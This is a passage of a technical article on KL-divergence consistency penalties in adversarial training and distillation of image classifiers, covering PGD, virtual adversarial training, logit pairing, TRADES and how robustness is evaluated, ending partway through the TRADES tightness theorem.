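# KL consistency regularisation between clean and adversarial predictions in adversarial training and distillation

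## Adversarial examples, KL divergence and knowledge distillation

KL consistency regularisation trains a classifier to keep its prediction nearly the same when an attacker slightly alters the input. Researchers developed it mainly for neural networks that recognise images. At every training step, an attack algorithm searches for an altered copy of each image that disrupts the network's prediction. The training loss includes a penalty that grows as the predictions on the original and the copy move apart, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. TRADES, published in 2019, is the best-known method of this kind. Adversarial distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger one that already resists attack, usually uses the same divergence as its loss.

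These methods address a network's vulnerability to small changes in its input. A network can correctly classify a photograph of a panda, then classify it as a gibbon after a change to the pixels that no viewer would notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that a single gradient computation was enough to change the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time. An unaltered image x is called a clean input, and an adversarial input x′ is a version that an attacker has altered, within a set limit, to change the prediction.

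### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes, logits of 3.8, 1.4 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number keeps the classes in the same order, but a factor above 1 makes the probabilities more extreme and a factor below 1 makes them more even. This scaling effect explains several failures of attacks, and distillation also uses it.

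The usual training loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives the true class y and the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.90 and 3.91 when it is 0.02. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights, θ, to lower the average loss over the training images.

### Attacks and min-max training

An attacker holds the model's weights fixed and changes the image's pixels to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole picture, so researchers fix a permitted region around each image. Most of the work here uses the ℓ∞ limit, under which every pixel value may change by at most ε. For small images, ε is usually 8/255, which means that each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may shift by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range.

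Those small images come mostly from two datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of pictures in 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. The networks are often ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers and about 11 million weights, or a WideResNet, which has wider layers. The numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and width factor. WideResNet-34-10, for example, has 34 layers at ten times the basic width and about 46 million weights.

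The attack in Goodfellow's paper, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps:

x′ ← Π[ x′ + α · sign(∇ L(θ, x′, y)) ]

Here α is the step size, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and Π moves any pixel value outside the permitted region back to the edge of that region. The search usually starts from a random point inside it.

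Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted x′ of L(θ, x′, y) ]

In standard adversarial training, the maximisation inside the brackets is the inner attack, and the minimisation outside is ordinary training on x′ instead of x, with the same true label. In practice, PGD approximates the maximum, which is infeasible to compute exactly for a large network. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights with the gradient at the worst input. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

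On CIFAR-10 they trained a wide residual network against a seven-step PGD attack with step size 2 and ε = 8, both on the 0–255 pixel scale. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass, so a training step with seven attack steps and one update takes roughly eight times as much computation as a normal one.

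Mądry and colleagues also found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted one fixed class for every input, though the same networks learned accurate classifiers from clean images. This is one reason to train a large robust network first and then distil it into a small one.

### KL divergence

Standard adversarial training compares the prediction on x′ with a label. A consistency penalty compares it with the prediction on x. For two probability distributions p and q over the same classes,

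KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a network predicts p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) on a clean image and q = (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) on its adversarial version.

| Class | Clean p | Adversarial q | p log(p/q) | q log(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.3649 | −0.2433 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.35 | −0.1181 | 0.5166 |
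| 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.0183 | 0.0458 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.2285 | 0.3191 |

KL(p‖q) is about 0.229 and KL(q‖p) is about 0.319. They differ because each weights the log-ratios by its own first argument. The largest term in KL(p‖q) comes from class 1, where the clean prediction has nearly all its probability, while the largest term in KL(q‖p) comes from class 2, to which the attack has moved probability. Papers differ in which order they use, and a result for one order may not hold for the other.

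The attack in this example fails to change the predicted class, which is still class 1 with probability 0.60. The KL penalty is positive anyway, because any change in the predicted probabilities raises it above zero, even if the predicted class stays the same. This is one reason why a lower divergence does not always mean higher accuracy under attack.

The opposite case is more serious. Let class 1 be correct, and let the network predict (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) on both the clean and the adversarial image. Every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the divergence vanishes, although the network is confidently wrong twice and the cross-entropy with the true label is about 3.0. A network that gave one third to each class whatever the image would have a perfect consistency score over the whole dataset. The penalty therefore needs a label loss beside it:

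loss = label loss + β · consistency penalty

The weight β sets the trade-off between fitting the labels and keeping predictions consistent between x and x′. Methods differ in whether they compute the label loss on x or x′.

If p puts all its probability on the true class y, KL(p‖q) reduces to −log q(y), which is the cross-entropy. Standard adversarial training can therefore be read as pulling the adversarial prediction towards the label, and a consistency penalty as pulling it towards the network's own clean prediction. Unlike the label, which is fixed and correct (barring annotation errors), the clean prediction changes throughout training and may be wrong.

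### Knowledge distillation

A third possible target is the prediction of another network. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to replace large models, or groups of models, with small ones that need less computation to run. They first train a large teacher, then train a small student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Those probabilities are soft labels, because they spread over the classes instead of naming one. The extra information is in the probabilities of the wrong classes. A good classifier might give a picture of a car a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot, and the student can learn from the ratio how the classes resemble each other. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that an image with high probability on more than one class probably lies near a boundary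 between them, which a label naming only one class cannot show.

A confident teacher leaves those ratios buried in very small numbers. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 4, the logits 3.8, 1.4 and 0 give probabilities of about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), compared with (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) at T = 1. The teacher and student use the same raised temperature during training, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards. Where true labels exist, the student's loss is a weighted average of two cross-entropies, one with the soft labels at temperature T and one with the true labels at temperature 1. The soft-label term is multiplied by T² because its gradients shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T².

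Cross-entropy with the teacher's soft labels equals KL(teacher‖student) plus the teacher's entropy. The teacher is frozen, so its entropy is constant, and minimising the cross-entropy trains the student identically to minimising the KL divergence. When one network supplies both predictions, as in a consistency penalty, neither prediction is constant unless the designer freezes it.

In early distillation experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained without any regularisation made 146. When the smaller network was trained to match the large network's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues also removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, having learned about them only from the probabilities that the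 teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. These results are all for clean inputs, and the standard method does not train the student to match the teacher on images that an attacker has altered.

### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is ideally the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted change to the image, but computing this exactly is intractable in general. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors, so a reported figure means little unless the attack is named.

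Weak attacks produce inflated robustness figures, often because of gradient masking. A model masks its gradients when they give an attacker no useful direction even though adversarial inputs still exist within the permitted region. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists the ways this happens: gradients may be missing or incorrect, vary at random between runs, or vanish or explode. Masking can be deliberate or arise by accident during training.

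Papernot and colleagues proposed training on soft labels at high temperature as a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Running the trained student at T = 1 effectively multiplies its logits by the training temperature T, which pushes the softmax outputs close to 0 and 1 and shrinks the gradient. Within months, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot also co-wrote, showed how to bypass this defence by building a substitute network, attacking it, and using the altered images against the defended model. In adversarial distillation, unlike in this early defence, the student trains on adversarial inputs.

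Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When the probability of the true class rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to step in. Dividing the logits of one CIFAR-10 model by a constant made PGD far more effective, although it didn't change the model's decisions.

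Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes and maximises cross-entropy;
- the same algorithm with a loss built from ratios of logit differences, so that rescaling the logits has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all.

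Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and more than ten points lower in 13. One model had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% under the full set of attacks. The version of Mądry's approach they tested lost much less, falling from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

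RobustBench is a public ranking built on AutoAttack. It excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at prediction time, because no standard attack handles those reliably. It also records the result of an attack tailored to a particular model if that attack is stronger than AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the second-placed model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a tailored attack. The leader, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. An undefended WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. CIFAR-100 is much harder, and the top model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

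Robust models generally have lower clean accuracy than undefended ones, but papers seldom show this because they omit the undefended baseline. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found a mean loss in clean accuracy of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 figure includes approximate architecture matches, and the mean loss is 13.96 points for the ten models with exact matches.

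The score also depends on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, described robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy late in training falls on test images while still rising on training images. In their CIFAR-10 runs, robust accuracy under PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 28.1% to 21.4%. Many papers therefore report both the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and the last. A gap of seven or eight points is larger than most differences between competing methods. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone let plain adversarial training match nearly all the newer algorithms of the time.

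Choosing a checkpoint by its test score leaks information from the test set into the choice of model. Rice and colleagues instead set aside 1,000 training images to decide when to stop. The ResNet-18 they selected had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen by test score.

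## Virtual adversarial training and logit pairing, 2015 to 2018

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, used a consistency penalty against ordinary image damage, such as JPEG compression, resizing and cropping. In one of their examples, a classifier gave "fox" a score of 27% in one video frame and 63% in the next, although the two frames looked identical.

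Their method, stability training, adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel of a training image x to make a copy x′, then minimises

loss = −log p(y|x) + β · D(p(x), p(x′))

Here p(x) is the network's class probabilities for x, and D measures how far apart the two predictions are. For classification, Zheng and colleagues describe D as the KL divergence, but the formula they give is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ(x) log pᵢ(x′). The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which is constant in distillation but not here. Unless training treats the clean prediction as fixed, minimising the cross-entropy also makes the network more confident on clean images.

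The label loss uses only the clean image. When Zheng and colleagues instead trained an image-ranking network on noisy copies as ordinary examples, its ranking score fell from 7,312 to 6,300, and to 5,065 with twice as much noise. For classification, they used the penalty to fine-tune only the last layers of a trained Inception network, a large convolutional model. On ImageNet, a dataset of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy under heavy JPEG compression rose from 61.1% to 67.9%, while accuracy on the original images barely changed (77.8% before and 77.9% after). Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) later found, in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, that the method improved robustness to a broader range of unseen distortions than training on distorted copies did.

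Stability training gave almost no protection against a strong attack. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the TRADES paper, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) trained their own version of it on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10. Clean accuracy was 94.64%, but robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) was 0.15%, compared with 47.04% for a network trained by Mądry's method. The result shows that consistency under random noise is a poor substitute for consistency under attack, though it does not contradict Zheng and colleagues, who had never offered stability training as a defence against PGD.

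### Virtual adversarial training

A network's prediction may be very sensitive to changes in a few input directions and barely sensitive to the rest. Random noise spreads over all of them, which for a CIFAR-10 image means 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so virtual adversarial training searches for the most sensitive direction and penalises the change in prediction there. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) extended it to larger experiments.

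For a change r to the image x, let

D(r) = KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) )

The virtual adversarial perturbation is the r that maximises D(r) subject to ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε, where ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of r. Unlike the ℓ∞ limit, this limit restricts the total change, so a single pixel can change a lot if the others do not change. The training loss is the cross-entropy on the labelled images plus β times the average of D at the virtual adversarial perturbation.

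D uses the network's own current prediction in place of the true label y, which is why Miyato and colleagues called the method "virtual". The penalty therefore works on images without labels. This matters in semi-supervised learning, where only a small part of the training set has labels.

To find the worst r by following the gradient of D, an attack has to start a small distance away from the clean image. At r = 0 the two predictions are identical, so D is at its minimum of zero. If D is differentiable there, its gradient is also zero and gives no direction to move in. The fast gradient sign method can start at r = 0 because it follows the gradient of the label loss instead.

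**The second-order approximation.** Near r = 0, the value and the gradient of D are both zero, so the first term left in its Taylor expansion is the quadratic one:

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

H is the matrix of second derivatives of D with respect to the pixel values, taken at r = 0. Among all r of length ε, the one that maximises rᵀHr points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. (An eigenvector is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch.) The maximum is

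½ ε² λ₁

For small ε, doubling β has the same effect as multiplying ε by √2. Miyato and colleagues kept β = 1 in their benchmark experiments and tuned only ε.

Logistic regression, which has two classes and a weight vector w, makes the formula concrete. If the predicted probability of class 1 is p, the penalty is approximately

½ p(1 − p) ε² ‖w‖₂²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. An image on the decision boundary therefore contributes about 25 times as much to the penalty as one the model classifies with 99% confidence, so training can lower the penalty by moving the boundary away from the data. Miyato and colleagues illustrated this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in two dimensions. Early in training, the boundary cut through groups of neighbouring points, and the penalty was high along it. Later, the network tended to give every point in a group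 the same label.

The quadratic form also shows that random noise increases D far less than the worst-case perturbation of the same length. A random r of length ε produces an average D of about ½ε² times the sum of the eigenvalues of H, divided by the number of pixel values. With ten classes, H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, because D depends on the image only through ten logits and adding a constant to all ten does not change D. On CIFAR-10, the average D for a random direction is therefore at most 9/3,072 of the worst case, or about 0.3%.

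Power iteration finds the leading eigenvector of H without storing H or computing its eigenvectors directly. The direct computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of pixel values, and for CIFAR-10 the matrix has more than nine million entries. Power iteration starts with a random direction d of length 1, then repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales the result to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the part of d along the leading eigenvector more than any other part, so d turns towards that eigenvector.

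The product Hd does not require H itself. It is the rate at which the gradient of D changes along d, so a very small step ξ gives

Hd ≈ [ ∇D(ξd) − ∇D(0) ] / ξ = ∇D(ξd) / ξ

The second gradient drops out because it is zero, and the division by ξ makes no difference once d has been rescaled. The whole procedure for one image is short:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of D at ξd, with ξ = 10⁻⁶, by backpropagation.
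3. Rescale that gradient to length 1 and call it d. Repeat from step 2 if more accuracy is needed.
4. Set r = εd and add D(r) to the loss.

One pass through steps 2 and 3 was enough in Miyato and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one power iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. They inferred that the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the second largest, but warned that other datasets or networks might need more iterations.

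A training step with K power iterations needs K + 2 backward passes: K to find the adversarial direction, one for the penalty and one for the label loss. At K = 1, training takes at most about three times as much compute as ordinary training, while adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes roughly eight times as much.

Miyato and colleagues treated r as fixed when they updated the weights, although r depends on the weights. In the 2015 experiments, the gradient through r was too volatile to be useful. They also treated the clean prediction p(x) as fixed, which is now called a stop-gradient, and this further improved test accuracy. The penalty then moves the prediction on x + r towards the prediction on x, but not the reverse.

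### Results with few labels

The main experiments in the 2017 paper used CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with 1,000 labels. The rest of each training set was unlabelled. The random version in the table applies the same penalty to a perturbation of length ε in a random direction. Entropy minimisation adds a loss term that makes predictions more confident. The figures in the table are test error on clean images, without data augmentation.

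| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, small network | 8.41% | 18.56% |
| Virtual adversarial training, small network | 6.83% | 14.87% |
| Best earlier method in the comparison | 5.43% | 16.55% |
| Virtual adversarial training, large network | 5.77% | 14.18% |
| The same with entropy minimisation | 4.28% | 13.15% |

The first two rows differ only in the choice of direction, and choosing it with one power iteration lowered the error by 1.6 points on SVHN and 3.7 on CIFAR-10. Random directions change from step to step and make the gradients noisier, so Miyato and colleagues tested whether less noise might explain part of the advantage. On MNIST, they averaged the gradients from nine random directions at each update, which reduced the noise early in training to the level of virtual adversarial training. The random version still did worse, even with its own best value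 of β. The gain was smaller with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, where the error was 6.67% without a penalty, 6.30% with random directions and 5.81% with virtual adversarial directions.

All of these figures measure generalisation to clean test images, which the method was designed to improve. Miyato and colleagues also ran one robustness test on CIFAR-10, in which a network trained with the penalty made fewer errors on perturbed images than one trained without it. They generated the perturbations with the same virtual adversarial procedure rather than a long PGD attack, so the test does not show how well the network would have resisted a determined attacker.

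### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, turned the idea into a defence. Standard adversarial training gives x and x′ the same label, but it contains no signal that x′ is a version of that particular x and not just another picture of a cat. Kannan and colleagues added one by penalising the squared difference between the logits z:

loss = label loss on x and x′ + β · ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

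The inner attack was PGD on the label loss, so it did not search for the image that maximised the penalty. The label loss covered equal numbers of clean and adversarial images because this gave better results than using adversarial images alone.

They had also tried the KL penalty from virtual adversarial training. On MNIST it improved on adversarial training, but logit pairing did better across several settings, with the KL divergence taken in either direction. They suggested two possible reasons, that the gradient of the KL divergence can become very small when the softmax saturates and that the divergence ignores any constant added to all the logits. For example, logits of (3.8, 1.4, 0) and (5.8, 3.4, 2) give identical probabilities, so their KL divergence is zero, but their squared difference is 12. Pairing removes such shifts, which doesn't change the predicted probabilities but may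 affect training.

Robust accuracy rose modestly on small images, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN. The improvement was much larger on ImageNet, where no defence had worked against multi-step attacks by an opponent with full access to the model. Kannan and colleagues trained an Inception network for about six days on 53 graphics processors and reported 27.9% robust accuracy at ε = 16/255, with clean accuracy of 72%. Their adversarial training without pairing reached 3.9% robust accuracy, and the best earlier defence reached 1.5%.

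The 27.9% figure depended on the attacks being targeted and taking at most ten steps. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. Researchers often prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet because confusing two similar dog breeds matters little.

Kannan and colleagues proposed two variants that take less computation because they need no adversarial images during training. Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits. Both methods add Gaussian noise to the training images. Squeezing reached 86.4% robust accuracy on MNIST, and clean pairing reached 39.1% on SVHN. These results were surprising because neither penalty compares an image with an altered copy of itself.

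### Longer attacks on logit pairing

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. They then ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps. At ε = 16/255, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly under targeted attack, and the attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%.

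Plots of the loss around individual test images help explain the difference. Around some images, the paired model had a lower and bumpier loss surface than an ordinary network. This form of gradient masking meant that PGD needed more steps to cross the surface, but it still succeeded.

The 27.9% figure came from an Inception network, but the released model was a residual network. In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted the new result but said that their published numbers came from unreleased models. The 0.6% figure therefore does not directly measure the model behind the published results, but it does show that the original attacks were too short to establish the original claim.

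Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, also pointed out that the released model had used only clean images in its label loss, while the original paper mainly recommended a mixture of clean and adversarial ones. They therefore trained each variant themselves and tried many combinations of PGD step size, number of steps and random restarts. A restart runs the attack again from a new random point, and an image counts as robust only if every run fails.

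The table gives robust accuracy on MNIST at ε = 76.5/255 and on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the usual limit. The default attack runs once, with 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. The strongest attack runs 10,000 times with 200 steps each on MNIST and 100 times with 400 steps each on CIFAR-10, using larger steps on both.

| Training | MNIST, default | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strongest |
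|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Label loss on clean images, with adversarial pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Label loss on both, no pairing | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Label loss on both, with adversarial pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Label loss on adversarial images, no pairing | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
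| Label loss on adversarial images, with adversarial pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Clean pairing and squeezing provided almost no real robustness. Their loss surfaces contained many local maxima where PGD got stuck, and for some images only a few of 10,000 starting points led to an error. A single run of SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them, did not expose the problem and left the squeezed MNIST model with 54.1% accuracy.

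Adversarial pairing performed better. Mosbach and colleagues used 1,000 test images, so the standard error is about one percentage point for most of the relevant figures. The differences on MNIST are close to that size and do not all favour pairing. On CIFAR-10, when the label loss includes clean images, pairing gains about three points, which is harder to attribute to sampling error, though robustness of 10.7% is still low.

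Mosbach and colleagues also tested Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The accuracy of the model that Kannan and colleagues had released for this dataset fell from 31.8% under a ten-step targeted attack to 3.6% under the strongest attack. In models that Mosbach and colleagues trained from scratch, adversarial logit pairing gave 0.8% accuracy under attack when the label loss used only clean images, and 16.5% when it used adversarial images. Training with the adversarial label loss but without pairing gave 16.3%, a difference of two test images, and 4.2 points more clean accuracy. Nearly all the robustness on this dataset therefore came from the adversarial label loss.

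Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing do not compare a clean image with its adversarial version, so their collapse is weak evidence about consistency penalties. Adversarial logit pairing does make this comparison, and its results are mixed. When the label loss was applied only to clean images, the penalty was the sole source of robustness, and the method beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. A consistency penalty can therefore produce some robustness on its own, but does not always do so.

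A likely weakness of both KL and squared-logit penalties is that training computes them only at the x′ that the inner attack finds. The network can lower the penalty by becoming consistent across the whole permitted region, or by shaping the loss surface so that the attack stops at a harmless point. Engstrom and colleagues also criticised the inner attack because, on ImageNet, it aimed at a chosen wrong class and so did not approximate the worst case that Mądry's min-max formula requires. TRADES keeps the label loss on clean images but, as Zhang and colleagues stressed when comparing it with logit pairing, chooses x′ by maximising the same divergence that it then penalises.

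## TRADES and its bound on robust error, 2019

TRADES stands for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization". In its usual implementation, the training loss is

loss = −log p(y|x) + β · [ maximum over permitted x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) ]

TRADES is close to virtual adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit and a longer attack. Zhang and colleagues added a derivation of the penalty from an upper bound on the error rate under attack, and experiments showing that a network trained this way could withstand a long PGD attack.

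### Natural error and boundary error

The derivation covers two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The network outputs one score, f(x), whose sign gives the predicted class, so a prediction is correct when f(x)y is positive. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0.

Robust error is the probability that at least one permitted x′ receives the wrong class. It has two sources. The network may misclassify x without any attack, which Zhang and colleagues call natural error. Or it may classify x correctly while x lies so close to the decision boundary that an attacker can push it across, which they call boundary error. No input belongs to both groups, so

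robust error = natural error + boundary error

Lowering one part can raise the other. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, cut into strips of width ε, with the true class alternating from one strip to the next. With ε = 0.1, there are ten strips, and an attacker can move any input by up to 0.1.

The Bayes classifier predicts the more probable class at every point, so it has the lowest possible natural error. In this example it classifies every input correctly, but every input is within ε of a strip edge, so the attacker can always change the prediction. A classifier that predicts +1 for every input is wrong on half of them, but no attack can change its prediction.

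| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always +1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

Which classifier is better depends on the weight w given to boundary error. Natural error plus w times boundary error is w for the Bayes classifier and ½ for the constant one, so the Bayes classifier is better only when w is below ½.

In this example the attacker can move x far enough to change its true class, so x′ often belongs to the other class. A shift of 8/255 in a photograph's pixel values doesn't change what it shows. The example therefore proves that natural and robust error can conflict, but not that they must do so on photographs.

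The constant classifier has no boundary error because it has no decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues also considered classifiers that assign half of the inputs to each class. For a family of smooth distributions that includes the Gaussian, they proved that the probability of an input lying within ε of the boundary is at least proportional to ε when ε is small. They also proved that a flat boundary through the centre of a Gaussian attains the minimum, which is about 0.8ε for a standard Gaussian in any number of dimensions, with ε measured as Euclidean distance.

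### Classification-calibrated losses

Gradient descent cannot minimise either error directly, because an error count stays flat as the weights change and then jumps when a prediction flips. Training uses a surrogate loss φ(m) instead, where m = f(x)y is the margin. A large positive margin means a confident correct prediction and gives a low loss.

A surrogate is useful only if lowering it leads towards the right classifier. Let η be the probability that an input x belongs to class +1. A score of α then has an expected loss of

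ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α)

The loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever η differs from ½, the best score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score overall. For the hinge loss, φ(m) = max(1 − m, 0), at η = 0.8, the best score is 1, with an expected loss of 0.4. Among scores of 0 or below, the best is 0, with an expected loss of 1. Choosing the wrong class therefore raises the expected surrogate loss by at least 0.6 above its minimum.

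It also adds 0.6 to the error rate at that input, since the classifier is then wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%. For other losses the two amounts differ and are related by a function ψ, where an excess error of θ implies an excess surrogate loss of at least ψ(θ). Zhang and colleagues took this result from earlier work by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe. The inverse of ψ converts a measured excess surrogate loss into an upper limit on the excess error. The last column of the table gives that limit when the surrogate loss is 0.02 above its minimum.

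| Loss | φ(m) | ψ(θ) | Excess error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(1 − m, 0) | θ | 2% |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(m) | θ | 2% |
| Exponential | exp(−m) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 20% |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + exp(−m)) | ½(1−θ)log₂(1−θ) + ½(1+θ)log₂(1+θ) | 17% |

All four losses equal 1 at m = 0 and exceed 1 when m is negative, so each is at least as large as the error count it replaces.

### The upper bound

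Let R(f) be the robust error of the classifier and N₀ the lowest natural error that any classifier could reach. Let S(f) be the average surrogate loss on clean inputs and S₀ its lowest possible value. Theorem 3.1 states that, for any distribution of inputs, any measurable score function f and any positive number λ,

R(f) − N₀ ≤ ψ⁻¹( S(f) − S₀ ) + P(f)

where

P(f) = average of [ maximum over permitted x′ of φ( f(x) f(x′) / λ ) ]

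The first term on the right limits the natural error, and P(f) limits the boundary error. The proof is short:

1. Subtracting N₀ from the decomposition splits R(f) − N₀ into the excess natural error and the boundary error.
2. Calibration limits the excess natural error to ψ⁻¹(S(f) − S₀).
3. The boundary error is no larger than the probability that x lies within ε of the boundary, whether or not the prediction on x is correct.
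4. If x does lie that close, some permitted x′ has a score of the opposite sign (or zero). The product f(x)f(x′) is then at most zero, and φ of that product is at least 1. Averaging over x gives P(f).

Step 3 removes the label y, leaving only the scores on x and x′ in P(f). The argument about classification error therefore yields a consistency penalty. Step 3 also makes the bound looser than it needs to be, because a misclassified input near the boundary counts in both terms.

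The average loss in standard adversarial training is also an upper bound on robust error, because the loss on each example, the maximum of φ(f(x′)y), is never below the error under attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that the bound may be loose and that a single term cannot express the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Their own bound has a term for each, and a designer can weight the two differently.

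### The sense in which the bound is tight

The abstract describes the result as the "tightest possible upper bound" that holds uniformly over all distributions and classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues support this with Theorem 3.2. It requires that φ(m) approach zero as m grows, which all four losses in the table satisfy. For any target θ between 0 and 1 and any tolerance ξ above zero, there is some distribution, some classifier and some λ for which R(f) − N₀ = θ and

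ψ(θ − P(f)) ≤ S(f) − S₀ ≤ ψ(θ − P(f)) + ξ

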